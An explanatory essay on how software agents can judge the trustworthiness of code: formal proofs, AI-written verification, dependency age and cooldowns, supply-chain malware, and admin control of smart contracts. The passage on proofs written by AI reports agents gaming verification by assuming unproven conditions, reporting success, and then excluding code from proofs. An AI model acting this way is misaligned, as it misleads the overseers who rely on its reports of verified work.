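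*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which advertised formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof. Two months after the paper's first version, *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) put the count at 16 across six projects. Cryspen says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that not all of libcrux's code is verified, but users who see only the "formally verified" label may not know that.

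The table shows where each search found bugs. For CompCert, it includes only bugs that produced wrong code.

| Software | Verified code | Specification, model or proof | Unverified code | Checking tools or runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The counts of zero slightly overstate the reliability of the verified code, because one of the 11 bugs in the distributed systems was a crash in code that a tool had generated from verified code. The generated code ran out of memory, which the proof didn't cover, and Fonseca and colleagues counted the bug with the surrounding layer. Still, an agent with limited time to examine verified software should spend most of it on the unverified code and the specification.

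### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs about code took so much work that few developers attempted them. Philipp's agents, running GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote code, and a prover checked 49,280 conditions on it. One encryption component needed about six hours of human supervision. Philipp estimates that a junior developer would have needed about six weeks, which is around forty times as long, or twenty times after allowing for review and preparation. This is a single comparison, but lean-zip, which took about two months and 660 sessions with Claude Code, also suggests that the work required has fallen sharply.

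Mistakes in specifications haven't become rarer in the same way. In one of Philipp's programs, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. The code met every condition because none concerned the order of the fields, but the first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. In another case, an agent wrote an encoding that was right for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Only tests against published examples revealed the error.

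The agents also cheated. When one couldn't prove some conditions, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent began excluding code from the proof instead. Excluding code is sometimes legitimate, so banning that too would have been wrong, and a person had to review the exclusions.

*SaltBench* (2026) examined 30 failed attempts by Claude models at proof tasks and attributed 17 to loose human-written specifications, 8 to difficult proofs and 5 to mistakes by the agents. One loose specification placed no requirement on the result for an empty list. The tasks are small programming problems, and a specification for a lending protocol leaves far more room for such gaps.

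Deciding what to prove is harder for software than for mathematics. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, but the theorem fits in a sentence and mathematicians agree on what it means. No comparable sentence defines what it means for a lending protocol to be safe. Certora (2026), describing its work on the lending protocol Suilend, says that "choosing what to prove is most of the work".

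AI can also help check specifications, though only up to a point. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote the specifications, code and proofs. Independent reviewers who looked for concrete counterexamples found mistakes that the agents' own tests had missed. But the paper concludes that nobody can prove a specification adequate, since that would mean comparing it with intentions that nobody has written down exactly. *SWE-Proof* (2026), in which models fix real software problems and prove the fixes, used a panel of language models to review specifications and treats their verdicts as evidence rather than proof.

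Proofs, like audits, could become a weaker sign of a careful team as they get easier to produce, because a careless or dishonest team can now have an agent prove some easy property and advertise its code as "formally verified". But an agent calling the code can attempt proofs too. Before making a large deposit, it could choose the property that matters to it, such as always being able to withdraw, and try to prove that the published code has it.

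Proof checkers have had bugs too. In July, Lean (2026) fixed one that could let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made a short, invalid proof of the theorem appear correct in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

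*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that such bugs undermine machine-checked mathematics in general, because one false statement in a shared library would let people prove anything. The logic is right, but it is a poor reason to dismiss honest proofs. The July bug required a malicious program running in the same process as Lean's core checker, and it didn't affect comparator, the separate tool that Lean recommends for proofs that may be dishonest. An agent does need to take the possibility of a dishonest proof seriously, however, because the proof may come from the same stranger as the code.

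### Checking a proof before relying on it

If the developers have published the proof, the agent can recheck it. It should use a current version of the checker from the official source, not a copy that came with the project. Checking a proof can run its author's code, so the agent should do this on an isolated machine with no credentials, and use a tool such as comparator if one exists. It should also confirm that the checker finished normally, since a build tool may treat a crash as a success.

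A proof that passes may still rely on unproven statements or leave out some files. The agent can list both. Much of this is a simple text search, but deciding whether an exclusion is reasonable takes judgement, as Philipp found.

An agent can't always repeat a proof. Certora's report on the lending protocol Silo V2 mentions rules that the company proved with a version of its tool that wasn't yet public. For those rules, the agent can rely only on the company's claim, much as it would with an audit.

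The agent then needs to read the specification, which is often much shorter than the code. The Silo report describes the contracts as correct "with respect to the formal rules written by the Certora team", so an agent that hasn't read the rules doesn't know what the result means. The agent can restate each rule in plain language and compare it with the call it plans to make. Before depositing money, for example, it should look for a rule about withdrawals, because a proof that the total supply of tokens is correct doesn't show that it can get the money back.

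A good way to find gaps is to break a copy of the code on purpose and run the proof again. In the vault example, the agent could make the contract pay each user twice as much. If the proof still passes, the specification is too weak or the proof doesn't cover that code. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes automatically. At Balancer, changing the rounding direction would probably have left both proved properties intact, which would have been a warning that nobody had specified the direction.

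Reports may also list assumptions separately, as Certora's report on another lending protocol does under "General Assumptions". The agent should look there for assumptions about price feeds, trusted administrators and limits on input size, and check those it can. It may be harmless to assume that nobody will deposit more than a certain amount, but relying on a price always being right could put the whole deposit at risk.

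Finally, the agent has to check that the proof is about the code it will call. If the proof is about source code, the agent can match the commit to the deployed contract, as it would for an audit. It still has to trust the compiler, which failed at Curve in 2023. Certora's proof about Blend V1 avoided that problem because it was about the compiled bytecode. An agent calling a remote service can't compare the code that was proved with the code that runs.

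## Age, use and past record

An audit or a proof covers only the questions somebody thought to ask. Years of use can also expose mistakes nobody thought of, because people call the code in ways its developers didn't expect and thieves search it for ways to steal. An agent can look up much of this history in seconds. A registry lists the date of each release and an approximate number of downloads. A block explorer shows when a contract went live, who has called it and how much money it has held.

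### Why survival is evidence

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 new contracts have a serious flaw, and each year thieves exploit half of the flawed contracts that remain. After one year, 900 contracts survive, and 100 of them (11%) are flawed. After five years, about 806 survive, and only about 6 (0.8%) are flawed. An agent choosing among the survivors takes a much smaller risk because most of the flawed contracts are gone, even though none of the contracts has improved.

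The flaws in this example are easy to find. If thieves find only a tenth of the remaining flaws each year, about 918 contracts survive five years, and 118 of them (13%) still have a flaw. A long record is therefore good evidence against obvious flaws but much weaker evidence against obscure ones.

Each extra year also adds less reason to trust the code than the one before. In Anderson's model of open and closed source, the remaining flaws turn up at a rate of about *K*/*t* after *t* hours of searching. If people search at a steady pace, the rate halves over the second year but takes two more years to halve again.

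A contract's age is only a rough guide to how much people have searched it for flaws. A contract that held $100 million for one year gave thieves far more reason to look than one that held $10,000 for five. The agent should check the history of the balance as well as the launch date.

Years of use without a known failure are also weak evidence of safety if nobody would have noticed a failure. Theft from a smart contract leaves a public trace, but a package that secretly copies passwords can have thousands of victims who don't know it.

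A past record is evidence only about the versions of the code that were in use at the time. Raj (2026), in *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads*, reports that attackers compromised keyv and two related packages in August 2026, when the three together had more than 500 million downloads a week. Those downloads came from the use of earlier releases, so they were no evidence about the lines the attackers had added. With a remote service, the agent can't tell when the code last changed, so a ten-year record is mostly evidence about the operator.

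### New releases and old ones

An agent that chooses an old release for its long record may get a version with known vulnerabilities. The newest release usually has the fixes, but hardly anyone has tried it.

New releases of even the most popular packages can be dangerous. In September 2025, an attacker altered a group of packages, including chalk and debug, that together are downloaded more than 2 billion times a week. According to GitHub, the bad versions were available for only about two hours, but their code rewrote cryptocurrency addresses in any browser application that loaded it. A security researcher told Krebs on Security (2025) that countless websites had a lucky escape because people dealt with the incident within hours.

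Two more cases followed in March 2026, involving axios and LiteLLM. Two new releases of axios, a package for sending web requests, contained a malicious dependency that downloaded a program for controlling the victim's machine. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group, and says axios is downloaded over 70 million times a week. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for less than three hours. In all of these cases, the registries or maintainers withdrew the bad releases within hours, so a project that waited a day or two before updating would have avoided them.

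### The case for waiting

GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, now has a default cooldown, meaning it waits until a release is three days old before proposing it. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which attackers' releases of popular packages often lasted only hours. It chose three days because that is longer than most of these attacks lasted and doesn't delay ordinary updates for long.

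William Woodruff, a security engineer, had reached a similar conclusion in November 2025 after reviewing ten attacks. Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, reports that in eight of them users could install the malicious code for less than a week. Woodruff calculated that waiting 14 days would have prevented all but the XZ attack, whose backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks.

Both reviews probably make waiting look better than it is. They cover only attacks that somebody noticed and that made the news, mostly on packages with many users. An obscure package may carry malware for years before anyone looks.

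Until recently, few projects waited before updating to a new release. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot had adopted its cooldown by the end of April 2026. Of the projects that kept the cooldown and set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days. The three-day default came later, so far more projects must be waiting now.

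### If everyone waits

The security blogger insanitybit objects that Woodruff's figures come from a world in which most people update quickly. If everyone waits a week, the first infections and the discovery of the malware may both happen a week later. Attackers could also adapt, for example by keeping the harmful part inactive until the wait is over.

Woodruff replies that malware can be discovered without victims, because security companies scan new releases as soon as they appear, even while everyone else waits. The strength of this reply depends on how much malware the scanners find without help. Suppose that of 100 malicious releases, scanners find 60 during the wait, and people discover another 20 only because early users get hurt. A project that waits while others don't avoids 80. If everybody waits, each project avoids only 60, which is still much better than none.

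Nobody seems to have measured how much malicious code scanners find and how much early users find. Amazon's scanning service Inspector is one of the sources for OSV's *MAL-2026-15877* (2026), a public advisory about a malicious npm package, so scanners do find real malware. But the XZ backdoor was discovered only because an engineer was running a test edition of Debian. Some people will always install early, because they test software for a living or can't wait, and a staggered rollout benefits from them.

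Waiting before updating also slows malware that spreads by itself. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes a fake version of Bitwarden's password tool that planted malicious code in every npm package its victim could publish. If maintainers wait before updating, fewer of them will install such malware and spread it through their own packages.

The figures from a world where users update quickly still apply to a single agent today, because its own choice hardly affects anyone else. The developers of a popular harness have more reason to worry about the objection, since their default can make thousands of projects wait the same number of days.

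insanitybit would rather see package managers restrict what a package can read and which servers it can contact. That would help against malware of any age, but it doesn't conflict with waiting, and a project can do both.

### What agents choose

An agent that waits too long to update can end up using a version with publicly known flaws. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) as groundwork for a test called DepDec-Bench. They checked each package that a pull request added or updated against the flaws that were public at the time. Agents chose a version with a known flaw in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%), and humans did so in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%).

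Most of these choices were avoidable, because a fixed version already existed in 87% of the agents' cases and 83% of the humans'. The agents' choices were harder to repair, because in 37% of their cases the nearest fix was in a new major version, which often breaks existing code. For humans, the figure was 13%. This suggests that agents tended to pick more outdated versions. Across all the changes, agents fixed 826 vulnerable dependencies and introduced 924, while humans fixed 1,975 and introduced 659.

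The difference between agents and humans is less certain than these figures suggest. Human pull requests added or updated about six packages each on average, and agents' pull requests about one, so the two groups were probably doing different work. A person who upgrades dozens of packages at once will fix many old flaws. Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether the tasks were comparable. The pull requests also predate the current models.

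In the YUL study, which used newer models, Sharma and colleagues gave agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, without mentioning any dependency. The researchers counted a declared version as stale if it didn't resolve to the latest release. Claude Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of the 146 runs where it used the expected package (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

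The results differ widely between ecosystems. In GitHub Actions, where a workflow can reuse other people's scripts, both models wrote an old version from memory in all 30 runs. Without those runs, the averages fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. For npm and PyPI packages, neither model declared an old version in any run, mostly because they used install commands that look up the latest release.

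An agent can therefore face both risks in the same project. If it writes a version from memory, it may get an old release with known flaws. If it runs `npm install` without specifying a version, it gets the newest release the settings allow, which an attacker may have published an hour ago.

A stale version isn't necessarily vulnerable. Some of the old versions in the YUL study were deliberate choices, such as an older release of the programming language Kotlin that still worked with the project's version of Java. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. That is a correlation, and people who neglect updates may also neglect security in other ways.

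Sharma and colleagues propose blocking every stale version and telling the agent which release to use. This worked in 39 of 42 stale runs for Opus and 52 of 54 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek sometimes flagged the message as a possible prompt injection because it named releases newer than the model's training data. In one run, the model rejected a real release as nonexistent.

Always installing the latest release removes the risk of running an old version with known flaws, but increases the risk of installing a new malicious one. If npm listed the malicious axios release as the latest, a tool with YUL's rule would have led agents to install it. The tool would be safer if it looked for the newest release that was at least a few days old and had no known flaw.

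### A wait with an exception for security fixes

A practical rule is for the harness to take the newest release that has no known flaws and has been out for at least the chosen wait. If every release that old has a known flaw, the harness takes the release that fixes the flaw, even if it came out that same day.

Suppose release 4.2.0 is two months old and has a known flaw, 4.2.1 is three weeks old and has none, and 4.3.0 came out yesterday. An agent following the rule chooses 4.2.1. If researchers then publish a flaw in 4.2.1 that 4.3.0 fixes, the agent switches to 4.3.0 at once. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones, assuming a wait of seven days.

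| What happens | Always take the newest | Always wait seven days | Wait, except for security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker's release lasts two hours | Installs it if the agent acts in those two hours | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Yesterday's release fixes a known flaw | Gets the fix | Keeps the flaw for six more days | Gets the fix |
| An attacker's release passes for a security fix | Installs it | Avoids it if somebody finds it within a week | Installs it |
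| Malware stays hidden for months | Installs it | Installs it | Installs it |

The third row covers another of insanitybit's objections, that someone who controls a package could publicise a flaw in an old release to hurry users onto a malicious new one. An agent should look for an advisory in a public database that names the fixed version, rather than rely on the word "security" in the release notes. It should then check the release's provenance record and compare its code with the previous release. If the flaw is in a feature the project doesn't use, the agent can wait to upgrade.

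The rule also misses fixes that nobody has labelled. Developers sometimes repair a flaw without publishing an advisory, or publish one days after the release. Meanwhile, a harness that waits keeps the flawed version because nothing marks the new release as an exception.

Tools handle the exception differently. Nesbitt reports that Dependabot skips the wait for security updates, and that Hex, the package manager for the language Elixir, skips it when the installed version has an advisory. In Ruby's Bundler, someone has to switch the wait off by hand. Bundler's design is awkward for an agent, because an agent with that ability could also switch the wait off for a bad reason.

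Dependabot's wait covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so it doesn't affect an agent that runs an install command on the user's machine. The harness can set the wait in the package manager instead. npm has had such a setting since February 2026, and pnpm, pip and several others also have one. Nesbitt found that the setting was still under discussion for the standard Go, PHP and Dart tools, and found no discussion of it for the Java tools Maven and Gradle.

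Some waiting periods are too short to give much protection. VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours and exempts a few trusted publishers, including Microsoft and OpenAI. The altered Claude Code extension stayed on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, so a two-hour delay would still have left users exposed for about nine hours.

The recorded age can also be wrong. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying commit rather than the release date. If a developer committed a version 100 days ago and released it yesterday, it already meets a seven-day waiting period.

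### When age and download counts mislead

A cooldown works best against a bad new release of a popular package. It is much less effective against a package that was malicious from the start, because fewer people are watching that package. The Hacker News reports that indexed-btree, the imitation of sorted-btree, appeared on June 18, 2026. The advisory for a related package, btree-time-index, came out on September 3, eleven weeks later. Even the 21-day wait that the security company Snyk uses for its automatic updates would probably have let indexed-btree through.

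The package's millions of downloads were weak evidence that users trusted it. Build services download the same package repeatedly, mirrors and scanners download everything, and a publisher can inflate the number with a script. The malware also deleted its own files and removed the trigger from the package's code after running, so a user who inspected an installed copy later might have found nothing wrong and so filed no complaint.

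The MALFEX malware campaign on npm shows that age can mislead too. It began in August 2023, according to Arghire's *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (2026). One person seems to have published 12 packages, and researchers flagged eight of them as malicious, according to The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026). Three of the eight were still on npm when The Hacker News reported on them in October 2026.

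One of those three, function-flag, accounted for 37,419 of the downloads. Its publisher first released it in July 2024 and last updated it in August 2025. In September 2026, an agent would have seen a package more than two years old, with a stable latest release and tens of thousands of downloads. The package would have passed any cooldown. But it averaged only about 45 downloads a day over its lifetime, and automated services could account for many of those.

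npm's new default would have helped more than the package's age did, because function-flag started its malicious code from an install script. Another of the packages, function-color, contained no malware of its own but listed function-flag as a dependency. An agent that judged function-color by its own code and history would have missed the problem.

Who uses a package is a better sign than its download count. If several well-known projects list it as a dependency, their maintainers have at least chosen it on purpose, and the agent can confirm the dependency in those projects' own repositories. It can also check whether downloads grew along with the number of such projects or jumped from nothing in a week. Few copycat packages have respected users, but a genuine package still has its users when an attacker takes it over.

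### Hacks soon after launch

Landsman and colleagues found that nearly 80% of smart contract hacks came within six months of a protocol's launch. That figure alone doesn't show that protocols become much safer after six months, because there may have been far more six-month-old protocols to hack than three-year-old ones.

Suppose 1,000 protocols launch, and thieves hit 1% of the open ones every half-year. At the end of each half-year, four in five of the open protocols close for lack of users. Thieves hit 10 protocols in the first half-year, 2 of the remaining 200 in the second, and about 0.5 in all later periods combined. So 80% of the hacks come in the first six months, even though an open protocol's risk never changes.

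The end of a study has a similar effect. If a protocol launched a few months before the researchers stopped collecting data, any hack after that cutoff would be missing from the results. To find out whether risk falls with age, researchers would need to divide the number of hacks at each age by the number of protocols that still held money at that age.

Risk probably falls at least somewhat as a protocol ages, given the argument at the start of this section. But an agent shouldn't treat a protocol as safe after six months, or assume that the risk drops by 80%.

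### Balancer's long record

Few DeFi protocols had a better record than Balancer before November 2025. It had been running since 2020 and had handled billions of dollars in trades, according to Rekt's *Balancer*. On November 3, security firms raised the alarm while an attacker was still taking money from the protocol, as Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reports.

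Part of Balancer's record came from code other than the code that was attacked. Balancer launched its first version in 2020, and the theft hit the second. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) report that their firm, OpenZeppelin, had audited an earlier form of the second version, before the developers added the part that the attackers later used. An agent that credited the attacked code with Balancer's five years of survival would have overstated the code's age.

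Still, Trail of Bits says the faulty rounding had been in the code for many years, and that when the developers introduced it, few people expected arithmetic problems to lead to thefts. Attackers turned to such problems later, as easier targets became scarce. So for most of that time, the contracts had survived attackers who weren't looking for this kind of mistake.

The billions in trading volume added little evidence that the code was safe, because the error cost each ordinary trade a fraction of a cent, too little for anyone to notice. It caused large losses only in a combination of trades that no honest customer had a reason to make. Heavy use is good evidence that the usual functions work for usual amounts, but weaker evidence that the code is safe when someone chooses the amounts and order of calls to cause damage.

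Several other protocols that had copied Balancer's code discovered that they had the same flaw. Before the theft, an agent could reasonably have counted each copy's clean history as some additional evidence that the code was safe, since each copy gave thieves another place to look. But the copies shared every mistake, so one theft made all of their records nearly useless as evidence on the same day.

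In October 2025, an agent could have been right, on the evidence, to prefer Balancer to a month-old rival and still have lost money. But it would have been a mistake to treat Balancer's long record as a reason to deposit everything.

### Contracts that people have stopped using

When developers release a new version of a protocol, the old contracts usually stay on the blockchain, sometimes with customers' money still in them. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) lists three thefts from such deprecated contracts that quarter: $4 million at Aztec, $2.1 million at Thetanuts and $1.34 million at Raydium.

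These contracts had survived for years, but they were no longer protected. Hacken explains that new audits and monitoring cover the current contracts, and bug bounties pay for flaws in what the documentation describes. Nobody had reviewed the logic of Thetanuts' old vault since its original audit. The money in the old contracts was as easy to reach as before.

zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* reports that attackers drained the old Aztec Connect system twice within a few days in June 2026, using a different flaw each time and taking roughly $2.2 million in each theft. Until that month, the system's age would have counted in its favour, even though both flaws had been there all along.

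Agents are especially likely to call deprecated contracts. A model may produce an old address from its training data, since years of tutorials give that address and only recent pages give the replacement. Agents also tend to call contracts directly, whereas people use the protocol's website. Raydium's developers had disabled deposits into the old contracts on the website, which protected people who used it, but anyone, including an agent, could still make deposits directly on the blockchain.

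Before depositing money in a contract, the agent should confirm that the protocol's current documentation lists the contract, that other people still use it, and that the bug bounty covers it. If the user already has money in a deprecated contract, its age is a reason to withdraw the money soon.

### The flaw in Zcash

Zcash is a digital currency that can hide who pays whom and how much. Its hidden payments go through a shared pool called Orchard, and each payment carries a mathematical proof that the coins being spent exist. In May 2026, the security engineer Taylor Hornby found that the rules for these proofs lacked a check. Anyone who knew about the flaw could have created unlimited counterfeit coins.

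*The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) explains that the flaw had been there since Orchard opened in May 2022. Expert cryptographers had studied the system for years, and BlockSec (2026) notes that several audits had missed it. Hornby found the flaw on May 29 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, one day after the model's release. Developers had completed an emergency fix by June 2.

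Orchard's privacy would have hidden counterfeit coins, so four years without a known theft were very little evidence that the code had no flaw. That record had looked like strong evidence, especially for a currency with so much money at stake.

Wilcox and colleagues think that nobody used the flaw before Hornby found it, partly because so many experts had missed it. This is plausible, though they work for or with an organisation that develops Zcash, and they say that users shouldn't have to rely on their judgement. They propose moving the coins to a new pool so that anyone could check the total. Even if nobody had used the flaw, owners lost money, because Zcash lost over 40% of its value after the announcement, according to BlockSec.

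### Better tools for finding old flaws

The timing of Hornby's discovery suggests that the new model mattered. He had been examining Zcash with AI tools since April, and he found the flaw within a day of getting a better model. His own work also helped, since he had built software around the model and pointed it at the right part of the system.

If tools like this become common, old records lose some of their value. In the earlier example, thieves find a tenth of the remaining flaws each year, and 13% of the contracts that survive five years still have one. A survivor's risk of being hacked in its sixth year is therefore about 1.3%. If better tools let thieves find half of the remaining flaws in that year, the risk rises to 6.4%, even though the contract hasn't changed. That is higher than the 2% risk a new contract faced in its first year under the old tools.

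The old contract is still a better choice than a new one with the same 20% chance of a flaw, because the new one now has a 10% risk in its first year. The risk is higher than before at every age, but it still falls as a contract gets older. However, developers can use the same tools on a new contract before launch, and if they do, it may be safer than the old one.

Better tools also make recent survival stronger evidence that a contract is safe. In this example, one year without a hack under the new tools lowers the chance of a flaw from 13% to 7%. Under the old tools, the same drop would have taken about six and a half years. An agent comparing two contracts should therefore give the months since the tools improved much more weight than the years before.

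How much attackers have already benefited from AI is disputed. zkSecurity argues that AI has made flaws much cheaper to find and exploit, so smaller and older targets are now worth attacking. It cites the security firm PeckShield, which counted between 15 and 20 hacks a month in the first quarter of 2026, around 40 a month in the second, and a record 50 in August. However, losses in August were about half of July's.

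Hacken disagrees about the cause. Its investigators could not trace any second-quarter attack on a contract to AI tools, and it calls the link between new models and the number of hacks speculation. Attackers rarely leave evidence of which tools they used, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence either way. PeckShield's counts also don't show the age of the contracts, which an agent would need to know.

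zkSecurity goes further and calls a three-year-old audit "almost worthless" in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed. The firm sells audits and an AI auditing tool, and the claim is too strong. An old audit that led the developers to fix five serious flaws still left the contract with five fewer. What the auditors' silence about the rest is worth is another matter, since a cheap tool may now find what they missed.

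Hacken similarly claims that years of history and the amount of money held failed to predict which protocols would be exploited. As with audits, a list of victims alone can't show whether this is true. But a contract's clean history is no evidence of how well somebody guards a key, and Hacken attributes 88.3% of the money stolen that quarter to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure.

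## Who can change the code after it has been checked

An audit, a proof or a clean history describes code as it was when somebody checked it. The agent may call the code months later, after somebody with the right key or password has replaced it.

How an agent can guard against later changes depends on where the code runs. It can save its own copy of a package or skill, and that copy will stay the same. Saving a copy of a smart contract doesn't help, because the money is in the contract on the blockchain, but any change to that contract is public. A remote service can change without any visible sign.

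### How an upgradeable contract works

The code at a contract's address normally can't change. *USCSA* (2025), a paper on analysing upgrades, describes how developers get around this by using two contracts. Users call a proxy, whose address stays the same, and the proxy runs the code of a separate logic contract, which the developers can swap for another. A deposit and a later upgrade work like this:

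1. The agent sends the deposit to the proxy's address.
2. The proxy looks in its own storage for the address of the current logic contract.
3. It runs that contract's code as if it were its own, so the tokens and the record of the deposit stay with the proxy.
4. To upgrade, an administrator replaces the address from step 2. The next call to the proxy runs the new code.

The new code controls everything the proxy holds. It also inherits token approvals, because users gave those to the proxy's address. Someone who approved unlimited spending two years ago, when the code had a good audit, has given the same permission to whatever code the proxy runs today.

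*The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) reports that 1,523 of 1,660 proxies in earlier datasets (91.7%) had never been upgraded, although a wider search found 83,085 contracts that had. The owners of a proxy that has never been upgraded may be careful, but they can still replace its code later.

Users deposited money in Kokomo Finance, an audited lending protocol, soon after it opened. On March 26, 2023, its developers upgraded the contract and, about five hours later, moved the deposits to an outside address. Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a study for Japan's financial regulator, notes that the upgrade also restricted withdrawals, so even users who noticed the upgrade immediately might have been unable to withdraw their money.

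### Who holds the keys

The power to upgrade can belong to an ordinary account with one private key, a group of signers or a vote of token holders. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) calls it a sign of bad governance when a single account controls upgrades to an application with thousands of users. Hacken reports that Wasabi Protocol lost $5 million in the second quarter of 2026 after someone obtained an administrator's key and installed a malicious upgrade.

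A multi-signature wallet is a contract that acts only when enough of its listed signers approve. In a 3-of-5 wallet, any three of the five signers can approve an action. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each signer's key or tricking that signer, independently of the others. The table shows how likely the thief is to get control.

| Wallet | Chance that the thief gets control |
|---|---|
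| One key | 5% |
| 1-of-3 | 14.3% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% |

A 1-of-3 wallet is less safe than a single key, because a thief has three keys to target and needs only one. Hacken's list of thefts from the same quarter includes a $2.8 million loss at StablR, where one of three keys was enough to create new tokens.

The estimated chances for the larger wallets are too optimistic, because signers often work together, use the same software and hear the same false story. A high threshold also slows the response to an emergency, since the team has to reach more people before it can act.

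### Delays that give users time to leave

A timelock makes administrators announce an action on the blockchain and wait before carrying it out. If the delay before an upgrade is 48 hours, users have that long to read the new code and withdraw their money. Deloitte Tohmatsu recommends a delay of 24 to 72 hours for critical operations.

Notice of an upgrade is useful only to people who can act on it in time. If a protocol takes seven days to process withdrawals and the upgrade takes effect sooner, a user who asks to withdraw after the announcement will still have money there when the code changes. An agent that finished its task before the announcement won't see it, so the harness or a monitoring service has to keep watching for as long as the money is there.

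The agent should also check which actions the delay covers. Some protocols delay upgrades but let an administrator change the price source immediately, which can be just as harmful. Letting developers pause the contract immediately is easier to justify, because they may need to stop a theft, but they could also use a pause to trap users' money.

Administrators may be able to change the delay. If they can cut it from 48 hours to zero without first waiting 48 hours, the agent should treat the delay as zero. Developers have a legitimate reason to want short delays, because announcing a fix two days early can show thieves where the flaw is.

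### What an agent can read on the blockchain

Many Ethereum proxies store the addresses of their logic contract and administrator in standard places, so an agent can ask a node for both. If the administrator's address has no code, it is normally an ordinary account with one key. If it has code, the agent has to read that contract too, and continue until it finds which people or votes ultimately control changes to the code.

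| What the agent can read | What should worry it | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The current logic contract and past upgrades | Unpublished source, or an upgrade since the audit | Future upgrades |
| The account that can upgrade | One key controls it | Who holds the key and how they store it |
| A multi-signature wallet's signers and threshold | One or two signatures are enough | Whether one person holds several keys |
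| The enforced delay and any announced actions | No delay, or powerful actions that skip it | Whether anyone is watching |
| Who can change price sources, create tokens or raise withdrawal limits | A less protected account has these powers | Break-ins on the operators' computers |

The last row matters because an administrator may be able to drain a protocol's funds without replacing any code. Nobody replaced a contract's code in either of the two largest DeFi thefts of early 2026. At Drift, the attackers took over the administrator's powers. At KelpDAO, the attackers fed false information to a service that the contract relied on, so they didn't need an administrator's powers.

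### Drift

Drift, a trading and lending protocol on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on April 1, 2026. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that a council of five controlled the protocol through a multi-signature wallet. Any two members could change the administrator, the price sources or the withdrawal limits, with no delay.

According to Deloitte Tohmatsu, the attackers had posed as a trading firm since autumn 2025 and deposited more than $1 million to gain the team's trust. They persuaded two council members to sign transactions that looked routine but handed over control of the protocol. Solana transactions normally expire soon after signing, but these used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely.

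On April 1 the attackers used the signed transactions to become administrators. They made the protocol accept a nearly worthless token of their own as collateral, raised its reported price and borrowed real assets against it. BlockSec counts 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. Drift later put the loss at $295.7 million in its recovery update.

BlockSec concludes that nobody stole the signers' keys. The wallet worked as designed when given two valid signatures, so an audit of its code would have found nothing wrong.

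An outside caller could have seen the 2-of-5 threshold and the lack of a delay. Both were public by March 27, when Drift moved to a new council, five days before the theft. The security firm QuillAudits says monitoring would have flagged this as a high-risk arrangement for a protocol holding more than $550 million. The caller could have seen that two bad signatures were enough to lose everything at once, though not that anyone had misled the signers.

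BlockSec and QuillAudits also report that, from March 23, somebody created accounts for storing long-lasting signatures, some of them linked to council members. The accounts were publicly visible, but they are easier to recognise as a warning in hindsight, because people also use such accounts for ordinary offline signing.

With a 48-hour delay, the change of administrator would have been public on April 1 but wouldn't have taken effect until April 3. The council might have cancelled it if somebody had been watching. Drift has promised delays and alerts for critical actions when it reopens, and says signers will use a separate system to check what they are signing.

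### KelpDAO

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether (Ethereum's currency) deposited by its users. Holders can move rsETH between blockchains over a bridge that uses a messaging system from a company called LayerZero. A service called a verifier watches the blockchain that the tokens are leaving and signs a message to confirm that they have left. A contract on Ethereum then releases the same amount of rsETH from its reserves.

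On April 18, 2026, this contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, for a transfer that had never happened. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft to March 6, when attackers tricked one of LayerZero's developers into running malicious software. They eventually reached the nodes that LayerZero's verifier used to check activity on the other blockchain, and made two of them report a false transfer. They also overloaded outside nodes so that the verifier relied on the two compromised ones.

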